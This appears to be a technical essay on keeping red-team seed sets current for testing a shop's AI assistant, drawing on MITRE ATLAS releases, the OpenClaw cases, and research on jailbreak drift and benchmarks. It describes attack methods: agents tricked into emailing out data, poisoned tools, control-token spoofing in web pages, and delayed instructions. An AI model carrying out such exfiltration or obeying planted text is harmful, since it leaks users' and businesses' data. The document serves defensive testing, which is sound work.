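$$\text{New}=B\setminus A,\qquad \text{Removed}=A\setminus B,\qquad \text{Changed}=\{\,i\in A\cap B : d_A(i)\neq d_B(i)\,\}$$

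A script that compares ATLAS releases should match entries by identifier because names change. In version 5.0.0, for example, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". A script that matched by name would list one technique as removed and another as added.

The dates in the file are too unreliable to replace a comparison. The version 5.1.0 data file for MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* gives 4 November 2025 as the creation date of the Triggered form of prompt injection, but the September release notes had already announced it. Another entry, Gather Victim Identity Information, has a modification date four days before its creation date. A script that selected entries by date would count the first entry twice and might mishandle the second.

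The technique entries also leave out some of what the tester needs. In the version 5 format, mitigations and case studies are listed separately, and each mitigation's entry identifies the techniques it applies to. A new case study can therefore change what is known about a technique without changing the technique's entry, so the script should compare the mitigation and case study lists too.

The file format can also change. MITRE's July 2026 file uses format version 6.0.0, which organizes entries by identifier and spells the date field names differently. A script written for version 5 would probably crash or, worse, report that everything had changed. MITRE (2021) publishes a schema, a formal description of the file's structure, with the version 5 data. Checking each new file against the expected schema before comparing releases would catch a format change.

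Most new ATLAS entries won't become seeds. The last eleven techniques and sub-techniques in the version 5.1.0 file all have creation dates in late October or early November 2025. They include Process Discovery, OS Credential Dumping and Generate Deepfakes, none of which involves an adversarial prompt. Only three of the eleven concern text that a target would read. One is Triggered, and another covers planting prompts in a public-facing application such as a ticketing system. In the third, Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, the attacker tells the model to wait for a later event, such as the user's next request, before acting. This entry is unusually useful because it describes how to write the text as well as where to put it. But ATLAS files it under Defense Evasion, so a tester who looked only at prompt injection would miss it.

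### One entry, before and after

Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) shows what the script can and can't do. In version 5.1.0, the entry had the maturity level Demonstrated and described an attacker who prompts an agent to send out data with one of its own tools, for example by email.

The later wording, in MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, adds that the data goes to a place the attacker controls, such as an inbox or server. It also adds that the tool itself may be malicious, or that a poisoned tool may change a legitimate tool's inputs and destination during normal use. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* defines this kind of poisoning as tampering with a tool the agent already has, for instance by altering its description or inserting hidden logic.

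The maturity level has risen to Realized, according to PromptRiskDB's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, a third-party copy of the entry. The page lists five case studies, four of them exercises by security researchers. The fifth is a real attack from September 2025. Someone published a copy of the tool that connects AI agents to the email service Postmark and waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week. They then released a version that blind-copied every email to their own address.

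If the Postmark attack is the reason for the higher grade, the grade is weak evidence of the risk from prompts, because the attack relied on malicious code and didn't need to trick a model. The evidence for the prompt-based route still comes from the four exercises. In that case, a script that moved every Realized entry to the top of the queue would prioritise prompt tests because of the Postmark attack, which used no prompt.

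Suppose the shop has given its assistant a tool for emailing customers about their orders. The script could then draft the following record, with a model and a person supplying the rest.

| Field | Draft | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS entry | AML.T0086, Exfiltration, Realized | Script |
| Reason for entry | Description now has two more routes; maturity raised | Script |
| Related entries | LLM Prompt Injection, AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Script |
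| Definition | The attacker's text makes the assistant email the discount code to an outside address | Model shortens MITRE's text; person checks it |
| Attack goal | An email containing the code reaches the tester's dummy mailbox | Person |
| Delivery | Chat window and product reviews | Person who knows what the assistant reads |
| Construction | Not in the entry; try the PIAtlas techniques | Model or person |
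| Exemplars | None in the entry | Generator or person |
| Harmless case | A customer asks for a receipt at a second address | Person |
| Success test | A program searches every email that leaves the test system | Person |
| Severity | Depends on who could use the code | Person |

The success test is the easiest field to get wrong. The shop's existing judge searches only the assistant's replies for the code, so it would pass an assistant that declined in the chat but emailed the code anyway. Even a judge that read the assistant's instructions to the email tool would miss an attack like the one on Postmark, where the tool added the extra recipient afterwards. The program therefore has to examine the emails themselves.

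The record also covers only the first of the three routes. A malicious tool and a poisoned tool need separate records because the attacker controls different things in each case. One changed paragraph in ATLAS can therefore lead to three seeds, and for two of them someone must build a fake tool before testing can start.

Case studies can fill some gaps. The one closest to the shop's situation is a June 2025 exercise by Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Its researchers built a customer-service agent that read an email inbox, looked up customers' records and sent emails to consultants. They then found the agent's inbox, used prompts to learn which tools and data it had, and got it to email out private customer records. The shop's tester could take two things from this case: email as a delivery route, and a second attack goal of getting the assistant to describe its tools.

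### From Zenity's research to ATLAS

Zenity says it built an open-source list of attacks on AI agents and worked with MITRE to adapt 14 techniques and sub-techniques from it for ATLAS. They cover poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, finding out which tools it has, stealing credentials, and collecting and sending out data. Version 5.0.0 of ATLAS added these 14 and only one other technique or sub-technique.

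In early 2026, Zenity contributed to five more techniques. Four concern agents' tools and browsing: harvesting credentials through tools, poisoning the data that tools retrieve, destroying data with tools, and "AI Agent Clickbait", which uses web pages to lure browsing agents into harmful clicks. Zenity says the fifth, AI Service API, was inspired by SesameOp, a case in which attackers controlled a backdoor through OpenAI's Assistants API. SesameOp is a real threat but a poor seed for the shop, because the attackers used an AI service as a hidden communication channel and didn't have to manipulate a model.

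These contributions fill a gap, but they make ATLAS grow fastest in the areas its contributors happen to work on. If a release has ten new entries about agents' tools and none about deception in conversation, the tester can infer little about which problem is growing faster.

### How long an entry takes

ATLAS has become much quicker at recording some attacks. The clearest recent example involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer without continuous supervision. MITRE (2026) investigated four cases that researchers had reported between 25 January and 3 February, and released its findings on 9 February.

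| Evidence | Date | ATLAS response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs shows that a poisoned tool can steal credentials | April 2025 | AML.T0086 created on 30 September 2025 | About six months |
| Zenity gets a customer-service agent to email out records | June 2025 | The same entry | About four months |
| Attack on users of the Postmark tool | September 2025 | Maturity still Demonstrated in version 5.1.0, but Realized in the OpenClaw report | Two to five months |
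| Four OpenClaw cases | 25 January to 3 February 2026 | Report and case studies on 9 February | 6 to 15 days |

The first three dates are probably accurate only to the month. The table also compares case studies with techniques, and a case study is easier to produce than a new technique with a stable definition. But at least one new technique followed quickly. MITRE's entry for *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* gives OpenClaw's skill registry as an example of where attackers publish such tools. Vectra AI dates the technique to version 5.4.0 in February 2026, which would be within five weeks of the OpenClaw case that involved a poisoned skill.

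Cunningham and Dotter credit the move to monthly releases and a faster process for analysing major events. OpenClaw was also an unusually prominent product, so a flaw in an obscure shop assistant's software would probably take much longer to reach ATLAS, if it got there at all.

### What the OpenClaw cases give a generator

The four cases make very different seeds.

| Case | What happened | Use to a generator |
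|---|---|---|
| Exposed control panels | A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, read stored credentials and used the chat to run the agent's skills | An attack goal, but no particular construction |
| Poisoned skill | Researchers hid a prompt in an add-on in a public registry, which made the agent run their code | An attack goal and a delivery route |
| One-click takeover | A malicious link changed the agent's settings and let the attacker break out of its isolated environment | None, as the attack exploited software flaws |
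| Remote control | Researchers at HiddenLayer planted text in a web page that misused the agent's control tokens and led it to run a script, which then added instructions to later system prompts | An attack goal, a delivery route and a construction |

ATLAS classifies the web page in the last case as an indirect prompt injection. The report's detail about control tokens, the special markers that separate parts of a model's input, shows how the injection was constructed. That construction corresponds to a technique in PIAtlas's structural spoofing class, and a generator could apply it to a product review. A pipeline that kept only the ATLAS identifiers would lose this detail, which is the most useful part of the report.

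The report's summary table is harder to use. It has no ATLAS identifiers, so a script must match techniques by name, and the names sometimes differ. For example, "Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application" in the data file is presumably the same technique as "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application" in the report. Several cells also span more than one row, so the text extracted from the PDF doesn't always show which maturity level belongs to which technique. The attack graph, which shows how the techniques connect, is an image, so text extraction loses it.

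MITRE uses the same sentence, about search results, messages and skills that inject instructions, to describe OpenClaw's weakness to three different techniques. Even if a pipeline extracted these descriptions perfectly, using them as seeds would give the generator the same seed under three names. The definitions in the data file are a better source.

MITRE says the investigation found seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw, but the report doesn't identify them. Many of the techniques in its table were already in ATLAS, including five from Zenity's 2025 contribution. A tester who wants to know what is new should therefore compare the ATLAS data files.

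MITRE also suggests giving priority to the most frequent techniques. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes these as chokepoints that attackers rely on, including direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to an agent's configuration. This is sensible advice for someone defending OpenClaw, but it rests on only four cases, all of which researchers found or demonstrated. The frequencies reflect what researchers looked for in one product over ten days, so they are weak evidence of what criminals will try on a shop's assistant.

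### When a test has an ATLAS label

A testing tool can attach ATLAS identifiers to its tests and report how many techniques it covers. An identifier shows which technique a test is meant to cover, but not whether the test could have detected the weakness.

Suppose a red-teaming tool has a test labelled AML.T0086 that asks the shop's assistant to send the discount code to an outside address. If the test copy of the assistant has no email tool, the attack can't succeed. If the judge reads only the chat, it will miss a successful attack. Either way, the report shows a pass for AML.T0086 without showing whether the shop's assistant resists the attack. The single prompt also tests only one of the entry's three delivery routes.

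Detection rules for ordinary computer networks have the same weakness. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, where Sundar directs research, studied 144 rules for detecting attacks in Windows security logs and concluded that ATT&CK labels alone don't show how deep or how good the coverage is. Its study of a campaign by the hacking group Volt Typhoon likewise found that high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in how defenders implement it. Neither study tested language models, but the same reasoning applies to them because one label stands for many possible attacks in both cases.

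A tester can check a labelled test by running it on a target that should fail. The shop could build a version of the assistant with the email tool, a fake code and no instruction to keep the code secret. If the test can't get even this version to send the code, a pass on the real assistant isn't evidence that it protects the code. The log should record whether the tool was available and whether the assistant called it.

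MITRE is developing emulation scenarios, which reproduce an attacker's steps and are closer to a real exercise. Cunningham and Dotter report that the first scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, with code that lets the user choose the model. In May 2026 MITRE still planned to release this code and connect it to Caldera, its tool for simulating attacks on networks. Scripts like these could show exactly what a label covers, although each would test only the variations its authors wrote.

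### Reading laboratory reports

Reports from AI laboratories have no common format or identifiers, so they need more interpretation than ATLAS releases. Laboratories usually publish them to show how a model performed, and any information about how to attack it is incidental.

For example, a scraper could use Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash to create a record for turn injection with a success rate and a high priority. But the generator needs more than a name and a success rate to write the attack. A model trained on text that explains the term could supply a definition, but another might invent one that is plausible and wrong.

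OpenAI's paper on GPT-Red describes attacks that imitate the target's reasoning, which gives a usable technique description even without any attack text. The goals in the paper's vending-machine test would also suit a shop. A scraper that searched only for tables of success rates would miss both the technique and the goals.

Some reports seem relevant but don't describe attacks on AI systems. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), written for Anthropic, sorts a year of attacks into ATT&CK techniques. A keyword search would match its title, its framework and its "Frontier Red Team" heading, but its cases involve criminals using AI to attack computer networks. A pipeline that missed this difference could fill the shop's library with network intrusions. Checking for ATLAS identifiers would help but wouldn't exclude every such report, because ATLAS also has entries such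 as Generate Deepfakes, in which the attacker uses AI as a tool.

Before extracting anything, the pipeline should therefore identify the attacker's target and determine whether the attack required a model to read the attacker's text. A model could do both for most reports and quote the passage it relied on. Quotations speed up review because a person can check one sentence instead of the whole document.

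### How accurately a model can assign techniques

The closest measurement in PIAtlas is encouraging but covers an easier task, labeling finished attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly agreed with one author's labels, but its labels matched exactly for only 56% of the records. If that rate held for reports, a person would have to correct nearly half of the drafts.

Reports are likely to be harder than finished attacks, which contain every technique somewhere in the text. An incident report may describe a dozen actions by the attacker, leave out the wording of the prompt and mention a technique only by its result. The ATLAS categories are also harder to separate than those in PIAtlas, where a claim of authority and an encoding look different in the text. ATLAS has one entry for poisoning an agent's tools, another for publishing poisoned tools and a third for poisoning the data that tools retrieve.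 A planted product review probably belongs under the third, but a model relying on the entries' names could easily choose either of the others.

A model's accuracy with ATT&CK may not predict its accuracy with ATLAS. ATT&CK is older and larger, and training data probably includes many more reports labelled with its techniques. A model that does well on ATT&CK can still confuse ATLAS entries that MITRE added or renamed after the model was trained.

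The tester can measure accuracy on ATLAS directly, because its case studies come with MITRE's own choice of techniques. The model would read the original reports without MITRE's labels and produce its own list for each. If *P* is the share of the model's labels that match MITRE's and *R* is the share of MITRE's labels that the model found, the usual summary is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If MITRE lists six techniques for a case and the model returns five, four of them correct, then *P* is 0.80, *R* is 0.67 and *F*₁ is 0.73. For building seeds, *R* deserves more attention than *F*₁, because a missed technique leaves a gap that nobody sees, while a wrong label leads to an unnecessary test that somebody may notice.

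The test should use only case studies that MITRE published after the model was trained, since the labels for older ones may be in its training data. Cunningham and Dotter count more than 20 new case studies in the latest phase of their project, which is enough for a rough estimate. MITRE's labels are imperfect, because its entries overlap and two analysts might label the same case differently. A second person could label a few of the cases to show how much disagreement is normal.

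None of this would test the fields that matter most for generating attacks. A model could identify AML.T0086 correctly every time and still write an attack goal that doesn't fit the shop or a success test that checks only the chat.

### How much detail to publish

Anyone who publishes an attack has to weigh its value to testers against its value to attackers. With ordinary software flaws, they can often wait for a repair before publishing. The one-click attack on OpenClaw is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-25253, an entry tied to particular versions of the program. The details of such a flaw are much less dangerous once users have installed a repaired version.

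Prompt injection doesn't fit this pattern as well. After Zenity's exercise with the customer-service agent, which ran on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Microsoft quickly fixed the problem and the researchers' prompts stopped working. But according to the case study, other prompts may still succeed. A fix can block particular wording without stopping the technique, so a description of the technique can remain dangerous even after the original prompts stop working.

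This weakens the case for withholding prompts while publishing categories, because attackers also have generators, and a capable one can write new prompts from a name and a definition. AutoPI did so for most PIAtlas techniques, with one example of each. Still, a tested prompt saves an attacker work, and people who wouldn't know how to write one can copy it. The organisers of the 2025 competition therefore had a good reason to restrict who received the successful attacks.

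The missing prompts are often less useful to testers than they seem. A prompt written for another company's agent may not suit the shop's agent, and a vendor may already have blocked it. The shop's tester would learn more from how the attack was built, what access the attacker needed, how many attempts it took and what the judge counted as success. The number of attempts and the success criteria would help an attacker very little, so laboratories have much less reason to leave them out.

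## How fast seed sets age and how often to refresh them

A seed set goes out of date when attackers find new methods, when developers train models to resist the old ones, and when the product under test changes. An attack's exact wording can stop working on the next model, but its method may stay useful for years. How often a tester should look for new seeds depends on how many of the attacks published each month use methods that the seed set doesn't already cover.

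AgentDojo's template shows how much a fixed text can age. It broke 10.4% of scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% on Claude Haiku 5.5, while earlier research had reported 30.7% for GPT-4o-mini. The set-ups differed, so ageing may not explain the whole drop. Damianakis and Psounis argue that as targets improve, a fixed benchmark increasingly measures how stale its templates are. On Qwen, rewritten versions that kept at least one of the template's techniques did far better, so the wording had aged much more than the methods. But rewriting helped little on Haiku, so the methods may have aged too.

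### How much of a new attack is new

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas and colleagues propose that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from older ones. A skill here is one reusable move, such as giving the model a role or hiding a word in a code. They studied 32 attack papers published over two years.

An automated pipeline first extracts the skills from each attack. Many of these overlap, so the pipeline compresses them into a dictionary of basic skills, chosen so that a few entries can rebuild any original skill. A language model then writes a readable description of each entry. (ReTA's reward for unfamiliar attacks builds on the same method.) To test their hypothesis, Dabas and colleagues used skills from earlier attacks to explain later ones. A small number of earlier skills usually explained a later attack well, and the explanations improved steadily as the dictionary covered more skills.

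Suppose a new paper describes an attack in which the attacker poses as an auditor, sets the request in a play and demands the answer as a table. The shop's tester would recognise all three techniques, even if they had never seen them combined.

Dabas and colleagues also trained models on varied combinations of skills instead of individual attacks. The models became more resistant to attacks they had not seen, including attacks spread over several turns, and still refused few harmless requests. Covering more skills increased resistance when the amount of training data was held fixed. These results support the hypothesis more strongly than the explanations do, because practice on old skills should help much less if later attacks were truly different.

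The explanations are weaker evidence because describing an attack afterwards is easier than thinking of it beforehand. A dictionary with broad enough entries could describe almost any attack. In PIAtlas, for example, forged reasoning falls under a known technique, although it was the most successful strategy in the 2025 competition. A pipeline that discarded every paper whose technique was already in the library would have missed it.

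Even if every skill in a new paper is old, the paper can be useful because it shows which combination works on current models. PIAtlas's 34 techniques make 561 pairs and 5,984 sets of three, far too many to test against every goal. Damianakis and Psounis left combinations to future work, so AutoPI's sweep doesn't search for them directly.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) labelled jailbreak conversations by technique and found that most combined several, with role play the most common. But combining techniques didn't clearly help. The most effective pair succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations, while the two single techniques with the most successes worked in 12 of 41 and 12 of 36. The comparison is rough because the tasks may have differed in difficulty.

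If Dabas and colleagues are broadly right, frequent scraping will mostly find familiar skills in new combinations. A tester with a good list of techniques could produce many of these combinations more easily by using a generator to combine entries. Scraping would still help find the rare new skill and show which combinations currently succeed.

### Evidence of drift

The case for frequent updates comes mainly from research on detectors, programs meant to recognise jailbreaks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

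This ageing is real, but the methods themselves may not have aged. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were made by drawing repeatedly from only 76 texts, taken from a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and combining each draw with a harmful request. Piet and colleagues simulated daily use by drawing ten a day, favouring either the texts with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest. Much of the drift therefore comes from some texts overtaking others in popularity, at a pace that depends partly on the sampling rule. A detector also learns wording, so it can miss an old skill in a new text, which makes the result compatible with *Adversarial Déjà Vu*.

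Piet and colleagues also varied how often they retrained the detector. The table shows the share of jailbreaks the detector caught when it started with one week of labelled data and wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts. Without retraining, it caught 95.5%.

| Labels used for retraining | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| The detector's own labels | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |

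The retraining interval hardly mattered when the labels were correct, but when the detector retrained on its own labels, going from weekly to monthly retraining removed almost all the benefit. If the detector started with a full month of labelled data, monthly retraining on its own labels did as well as weekly retraining. Piet and colleagues ran each of these variations only once, so small differences mean little. The results suggest that accurate review matters more for seed sets than a very short refresh interval, though they come from a detector rather than an attack library.

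Gradual drift is also easier to handle than new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks absent from the dataset. It caught only 10% and 14% of their successful prompts, respectively. A separate monitor caught 51% and 79% by keeping the suspected jailbreak, replacing its request with other harmful requests and checking whether a model complied. A more recent paper, *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), still treats changing jailbreak strategies as a central problem for detectors.

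These findings support refreshing seed sets regularly and having a way to react quickly when something unusual appears. They don't establish an ideal interval, particularly for attacks on agents, because the 2023 dataset contains only single messages that people wrote to chatbots.

### How long a new method waits

If new attacks appear evenly over time and the tester refreshes the library every *T* days, an attack waits *T*/2 days on average before the next refresh. With a review time of *r* days and a publication delay of *p* days between an attack's first use and its appearance in public, the mean delay is

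$$D=p+\frac{T}{2}+r$$

The figures in the table are illustrative. The 60-day publication delay is the same for every schedule because scrapers can find only published attacks.

| Schedule | Mean wait for refresh | Review | Mean delay after publication | Mean delay after first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly scrape | 3.5 days | 5 days | 8.5 days | 68.5 days |
| Monthly scrape | 15 days | 5 days | 20 days | 80 days |
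| Half-yearly manual review | about 91 days | 10 days | about 101 days | about 161 days |

The monthly scrape is five times as fast as the half-yearly review when measured from publication, but only twice as fast when measured from first use. Scraping weekly instead of monthly saves another 11.5 days, or about 14% of the total, but only if the reviewer can keep up.

The delay also determines how many published methods are missing from the library. If six useful methods appear each month, or 0.2 a day, an average delay of 20 days means that about four are missing at any time, and a delay of 101 days means that about 20 are. The difference matters much less if most of these methods are combinations that the generator would have tried anyway.

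### How many candidates are worth reading

Suppose a monthly scrape finds 60 candidates and only six contain anything new. A filter finds 90% of the new ones (its recall) and wrongly passes 10% of the redundant ones (its false-positive rate). On average it passes

$$6\times0.9=5.4\ \text{new}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 54\times0.1=5.4\ \text{redundant}$$

The reviewer reads about 11 candidates instead of 60 and rejects half of them. The filter also discards 0.6 new methods a month, or about seven a year.

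These figures are illustrative too, and six may be too high. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for work from 2022 to August 2026 and found 271 candidate attack studies or methods. Removing duplicates and out-of-scope work left 116 distinct attacks, or about two a month, and even a distinct attack may use only old skills. If only two of the 60 candidates were new methods, the same filter would pass 1.8 new and 5.8 redundant ones, and the reviewer would reject about three-quarters of them. The filter would seem worse, though only the share of new methods among the candidates had changed.

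An average recall of 90% can also hide poor performance on the most unusual attacks, as the detector's results on AutoDAN and GCG suggest. To check for this, the reviewer could give the filter older papers whose novelty people have already judged, including some that introduced a new skill. This would be quicker than reading a random sample of the candidates the filter rejects. The roughly 49 rejected candidates contain only 0.6 new methods, so reading ten of them a month would turn up a missed method about once every eight months.

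### When the seeds change between two tests

Refreshing the seeds makes results harder to compare over time. Fang and colleagues point out that manual updates and differing settings already make it hard to keep a set of attacks current for such comparisons.

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has a jailbreak benchmark that sends models harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten as jailbreaks. It measures how much the share of safe answers falls. The average fall was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, warn against taking this as evidence that models have become safer, because the models, seeds, attacks and judge all changed. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average fall of about 21 points, close to the old figure, so the choice of models may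 explain much of the difference.

Changing the judge alone can change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated, unmodified requests had an apparent success rate of 100% when the judge checked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model assessed the answers.

Testers can't always correct for the judge's errors afterwards either. When Maple and colleagues compared their judge with human labels, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and correctly flagged 83.6% of unsafe ones. At those rates, it would be expected to flag at least 37.9% of all responses in the benchmark, but it flagged only 18.65% under attack. The judge must have behaved differently on the benchmark's responses, so those error rates can't be used to correct its results.

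### A frozen set and a changing set

A tester can keep one set frozen for comparison and update another to discover new weaknesses, then report results on both with each set's version number. Suppose the shop tests version 1 of its assistant in spring and version 2 in autumn, with one attempt per test case. The frozen set has 200 cases, and each edition of the changing set has 100.

| ASR with one attempt | Version 1 | Version 2 |
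|---|---|---|
| Frozen set | 20% | 10% |
| Changing set, spring edition | 25% | not run |
| Changing set, autumn edition | 45% | 30% |

If the tester had run only the current edition each time, ASR would have risen from 25% to 30%, and version 2 would look worse. The frozen set points the other way. Running version 1 on the autumn edition explains why. If *Aᵥ*(*S*) is the ASR of version *v* on set *S*, then

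$$A_2(S_2)-A_1(S_1)=\big[A_2(S_2)-A_1(S_2)\big]+\big[A_1(S_2)-A_1(S_1)\big]$$

Here the rise of 5 points is a 20-point increase from harder seeds minus a 15-point improvement in the assistant. This calculation requires a working copy of the assistant's old version, so the shop should keep one when it can. If it can't, the frozen set is the only way to compare the two tests.

If a generator writes new attacks from the seeds on every run, the tester has to fix the generator, its settings, the number of attempts and the judge, as well as the seeds, to compare runs. Replaying stored attacks gives a stricter comparison, but it measures resistance only to those texts. Google DeepMind's old prompts, for example, worked on Gemini 2.5 far less often than new ones did. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the 2025 competition in their own evaluations.

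Attacks that break every model can't show which model is safer, so the strongest attacks don't necessarily make the best frozen set. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) ran four attack methods on four small models and selected prompts from the results to make a benchmark of single-message attacks. They tested it on ten other models. Separability in the table is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

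| How they selected prompts | Average ASR | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 86.7% |
| Those that broke the most small models | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| The best prompts for each goal in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% |

Selecting the best prompts for each goal reduced success somewhat but distinguished almost as many pairs as random selection did. A frozen set built this way would also cover all the goals.

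Zhang and colleagues' benchmark uses the same prompts for every model, and rerunning the pipeline produces a new edition. A tester who replaces a frozen set like this should run both editions on at least one common model. A set is due for replacement when nearly every case fails on every model, or when there is good reason to think developers have trained on it.

### Published seeds in training data

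Published seeds can enter a model's training data by accident, when a developer collects text from the web, or on purpose. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a deliberate case, in which researchers built training data from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. For each request, they generated several jailbreaks and kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. The researchers used other datasets to test the trained models' resistance to jailbreaks.

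Training a model to resist known attacks is fine, but if another tester later ran HarmBench on one of those models, a low attack success rate would partly reflect training on the same requests.

Testers can check whether a model has learned to recognise published seeds by writing private ones with the same goals and constructions and keeping them off the internet. Suppose the published seeds succeed 5% of the time on a new model and the private ones 20%. If both succeed 30% of the time on an older model trained before the published seeds came out, the new model has probably learned to recognise the published texts, because stronger private seeds would likely have done better on the older model too.

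MLCommons divides its test requests into a public practice set and a private official set, and it doesn't disclose the jailbreaks it applies to them. Maple and colleagues used the practice set for version 1.0 and intend to move to the official one. Until then, leakage could inflate the reported fall in safe answers under jailbreaks, because a model trained on the plain requests may refuse them more often without becoming equally resistant to the jailbreak versions.

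Secrecy makes results harder to check, so MLCommons lets authorised auditors and researchers examine the evidence. Zhang and colleagues instead rely on regular new editions, which should work against memorised wording. But a new edition wouldn't help much if it reused the same 200 HarmBench goals and four attack methods and developers had trained on them.

The shop can publish the name and definition of a category such as SHOP-07 and keep the exemplars private. It should also check whether its model provider may train on test conversations, because if so, running the frozen set could leak it into the training data.

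### Dividing the work between pipeline and reviewer

MLCommons uses a program and then two people to choose attack goals from its practice set of about 12,000 requests. The program sends them to 12 models and keeps the requests that draw an unsafe response from at least two. It then ranks these by how many models responded safely and keeps the top 75 in each of 11 hazard categories. The two people choose 24 from each category, 264 in total. They look for clear, short requests that will work with many kinds of jailbreak, and return to the pool if they need replacements.

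The program does work that would take people far too long, and the reviewers make a judgement that is hard to reduce to a score. But the reviewers see only the requests that the program passes. They never see a serious request that just one of the 12 models answered, and the preference for short requests may exclude realistic ones that need more context. Maple and colleagues also acknowledge that the final seeds aren't a random sample of each hazard.

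MLCommons configures its attacks by trying different settings on about 15 development requests, and both human reviewers and language-model judges assess the responses. The final test excludes these requests, so the attacks can't be tuned to the requests used for scoring.

Piet and colleagues suggest a different arrangement for detectors, in which the detector would retrain itself on routine traffic and the separate monitor would flag unfamiliar attacks for an analyst, who could add examples to the training data. People would then spend their time on sudden changes, where the detector performs worst.

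The shop's tester could combine these ideas in a monthly scrape. The pipeline would remove duplicates, label each method's techniques and try the code on the test assistant. The tester would then review the 11 or so remaining candidates, check that they suit the shop, and decide which to add to the changing set. The tester could leave out methods that use known skills in a combination the generator already tries, unless they succeed where the existing attacks fail.

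The attack goals need a review when the shop's discount policy changes or the assistant gets a new tool. They don't need a monthly review, because new research papers rarely affect them. A serious incident in a similar product should also trigger an immediate review, since even a weekly schedule could leave the shop exposed for days.
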